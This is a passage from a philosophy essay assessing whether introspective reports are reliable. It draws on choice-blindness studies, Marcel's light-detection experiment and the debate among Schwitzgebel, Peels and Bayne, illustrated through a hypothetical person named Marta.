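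Critics have also questioned the conclusion about causes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. It also objects to Nisbett and Wilson's argument that, because participants and outside observers gave similar explanations, the participants' explanations also seemed to be guesses. If a participant knows that she liked a film because it was funny, an observer may well guess the same. Other critics reanalysed one of the experiments and found evidence that participants did have access to their reasons.

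Hall, Johansson and colleagues complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that nobody was continuing this research, and offered their own experiments on "choice blindness" as a remedy. In the original study, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, the experimenter showed participants photographs of two women whom an independent group had judged equally attractive. On some trials he secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants often failed to notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

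The effect extends beyond similar faces. In a later experiment with jams and teas, participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit, or vice versa, participants noticed no more than half the time. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out the possibility that some people noticed but were too polite to say so.

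As in the stockings experiment, the experimenters knew the truth without relying on introspection, because they had seen which photograph the participant chose. But the participant was reporting a choice made seconds earlier and his reasons for it. He reasonably took the photograph in his hand as a record of his choice, and his first mistake was about the photograph, not about his mind. If he said he liked the woman's earrings, he may well have liked them at that moment.

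Participants in choice blindness studies explained choices they hadn't made with about as much detail and confidence as choices they had. This gives Marta a reason not to rely on how confident she feels, though it is not direct evidence against her report that she is cold.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some of the choices an interviewer first helped participants describe how they had chosen. In those cases, participants detected the switch 80 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that people can gain access to their decisions if they go about it in the right way. A more mundane explanation is that describing a choice in detail makes the face easier to remember. Either way, the result matters for Goldman's question about conditions, because reports that are unreliable when made casually may be much better after careful questioning.

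### Reports of current experience

Psychologists have more trouble checking reports of what someone is experiencing now. *The empirical case against introspection* (Peels 2016) discusses an experiment by Anthony Marcel in which people looked at a fixed point while a light off to one side sometimes brightened slightly. If they felt that a light had come on, they had to signal it by blinking, pressing a button or saying "yes". In some later trials, Marcel asked them to guess instead. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers when there was a light, followed by the percentage when there wasn't.

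| How participants answered | Reporting, early trials | Reporting, later trials | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking | 65 and 38 | 78 and 30 | 88 and 20 |
| Pressing a button | 63 and 42 | 68 and 33 | 83 and 20 |
| Speaking | 55 and 43 | 58 and 40 | 80 and 25 |

Someone who couldn't detect the light would say "yes" equally often with and without it. In the early trials, people who spoke did only a little better than that, but they did much better when they guessed. Participants also often contradicted themselves, blinking to signal a light while indicating with their hand that they had noticed none.

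Marcel knew whether the light had brightened, but not whether the participant experienced it. A participant who experienced nothing and honestly said "no" was right about her experience, even if the light had brightened. The contradictions are therefore better evidence of introspective error than the percentages. Peels suggests that the way people answer may change what they experience, so that getting ready to blink makes them more sensitive to light. This could explain differences between trials. It less easily explains two conflicting answers given at once, unless a person can have more than one kind of awareness of a single experience, a possibility Marcel took seriously.

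Peels's other reply is more convincing. The change in the light was so slight that almost any source of belief might be unreliable about it. Marta would also struggle to say whether she was cold if she felt only the slightest chill for a fraction of a second. Marcel's results therefore give her little reason to doubt reports about strong sensations.

In his best-known example, Schwitzgebel says that most people think they see a wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps thirty degrees across. But their eyes can detect fine detail only in an area one or two degrees across, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Someone can test this by staring straight ahead and slowly moving a playing card in from the side. She will probably have to bring it almost to the centre before she can tell a jack from a queen.

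Schwitzgebel admits that this doesn't settle what people experience, because expectation might fill in detail that their eyes don't detect. His main evidence is that most of the people he has talked to change their minds once they learn to attend to one place while looking at another. They then say that only a tiny area was ever clear. Unless the exercise changes what they see, they must have been wrong either before or after it. This evidence comes from conversations, not a controlled experiment, but it concerns current experience.

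Bayne accepts that people were wrong at first about how much they see clearly, but he doesn't blame introspection. In his view, "I see a wide area clearly" is a general belief that people form by keeping track of their experience over time. When they hold a card off to one side and introspect, they correctly report that it looks blurred. Schwitzgebel needs to trust these reports to correct the general belief, so his argument can hardly show that both are unreliable.

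In a different defence, Peels says that even if people are wrong to think they have all the detailed experiences at once, they are right that it seems to them that they do. But Schwitzgebel distinguishes two meanings of "seems". If it means that people are inclined to judge that they see everything clearly, Peels is right, but nobody denied it. If it means that their visual experience is like that, Peels is assuming what Schwitzgebel disputes.

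Reports of emotions are harder to check. Schwitzgebel's wife sometimes tells him he seems angry about doing the dishes. He reflects, finds no anger and denies it, but he thinks she is usually right because she reads his face better than he introspects. Her judgement has the same weakness as the headband, since people learn what an angry face looks like partly from what others say they feel. He might also be angry without feeling angry, in which case his denial would be a true report of his experience. Bayne adds that boredom, anxiety and irritation may blend into one another. Someone who can't say which she feels may be introspecting well but lack a word for the mixture.

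If people disagree about something they probably have in common, their disagreement can reveal a mistake without any outside measure. At a seminar in 2002, 17 philosophers said that thinking has a distinctive feel, apart from images and inner speech, and 8 said that it doesn't. If their minds are alike in this respect, at least 8 of the 25 were wrong. But Bayne thinks the two sides may use "phenomenal consciousness" differently, so the vote may not reflect introspective error.

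Mental imagery allows a better test, because we might expect people with vivid images to do better at tasks such as imagining how an object would look when rotated. Of the studies Schwitzgebel cites, Peels counts 21 that found no such connection, 10 that found one and 13 with mixed results. Schwitzgebel thinks these results cast doubt on the accuracy of people's reports. Peels replies that one person's "vivid" may be another's "dim", and that rotating an image may not depend on how vivid it is. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that a positive result would have been weaker evidence for the reports' accuracy than it seemed.

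### Which reports the evidence supports

Peels concludes that none of the five scientific arguments he examines shows introspection to be unreliable, partly because several of them don't concern introspection. In surveys from the 1930s to the 1950s, for example, only 9 to 41 per cent of people said they dreamed in colour, and the figures were much higher from the 1960s, after colour films became common. Peels points out that people filling in a questionnaire are remembering their dreams, not introspecting them. Similarly, he says that sighted people who don't realise they can locate a wall by its echoes are mistaken about an ability, and at most fail to notice some of their experiences.

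That second reply depends on what "unreliable" means. *On the Unreliability of Introspection* attributes to Schwitzgebel the thesis that people are prone to ignorance and error about their own experience, and Schwitzgebel says that a source can be unreliable by giving no answer as well as a wrong one. But Marta concludes only that her introspective reports are mostly true, so cases where introspection gives her no answer to report don't count against her conclusion.

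Philosophers need to be careful when they reply that a mistaken judgement wasn't introspective. If they say this about every mistake, introspection will look reliable whatever the evidence. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* warns against setting the standard for introspection too high, and allows that even some confabulated judgements may count as introspective. Also, if someone can't tell which of their reports are introspective, evidence that introspection is reliable won't help them decide which to trust.

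Bayne thinks introspection is secure for some kinds of state and insecure for others, a less sweeping conclusion than either Peels's or Schwitzgebel's. Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright red object in plain view, but says that generalising from such cases would bias the assessment of introspection. Bayne answers that generalising from the hard cases would bias it too.

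Bayne suggests one reason for the difference. When Marta reports that she seems to see a red tomato, she is usually also disposed to judge that there is one in front of her. He calls such a report scaffolded. If she only imagines a tomato, she has no matching judgement about her surroundings, so her report is freestanding. Bayne thinks scaffolded reports tend to be more secure because people can use their perceptual judgements to calibrate them.

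Scaffolding also makes these reports easier for others to check. If Marta says that one tomato looks red to her and another green, a friend can ask her to sort a bowlful. Bayne argues that if a mismatch between people's reports and their abilities counts against the reports, a match should count in their favour. He thinks such matches are normal in perception. They provide some support from outside introspection, although they can't show that red things look the same to Marta as to her friend.

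In *Introspection and Belief*, Caporuscio (2021) gives a more general reason why some reports do better, distinguishing infallible introspective beliefs from informative ones. The belief "I am feeling this" can't be false, but it doesn't identify the feeling. Marta has to interpret her experience to judge that she is anxious rather than excited, or hungry rather than bored. Caporuscio thinks Marta can go wrong here in much the same ways as when she judges from the clouds that a storm is coming. So the certainty of infallible beliefs is not evidence for informative ones.

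Bayne is more willing to let introspection count as evidence of its own reliability. He notes that some introspective judgements feel especially certain, such as a judgement about the pain of a pinch, and he thinks this gives them a little justification. Vision is similar, since people can often see whether their view is foggy or clear. But people learned that fog leads to mistakes because they could walk up to things and find out what they were. Without a similar test for introspection, Marta can't know whether her judgements are more likely to be right when they feel certain.

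The evidence therefore supports some of the ten reports Marta made in her kitchen better than others. She can check her rough judgements of hunger against what she then eats, and her report that she seems to see something red against what she can pick out. Her reports of cold, pain and itching get some support from the sensations' usual causes and from what relieves them, at least when the sensations are strong. Her reports of being bored and of being annoyed with her landlord are harder to check, and her success in judging hunger doesn't show that they are reliable.

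One would expect such uneven results from tests that can fail. If introspection is good at some things and bad at others, a procedure that always confirmed every kind of report would be suspect. The studies of mental imagery could have found a clear connection between vividness and performance, but mostly they didn't. By contrast, people sorting tomatoes could have put the red ones with the green, so when they sort them successfully, their success supports what they say about how the tomatoes look.
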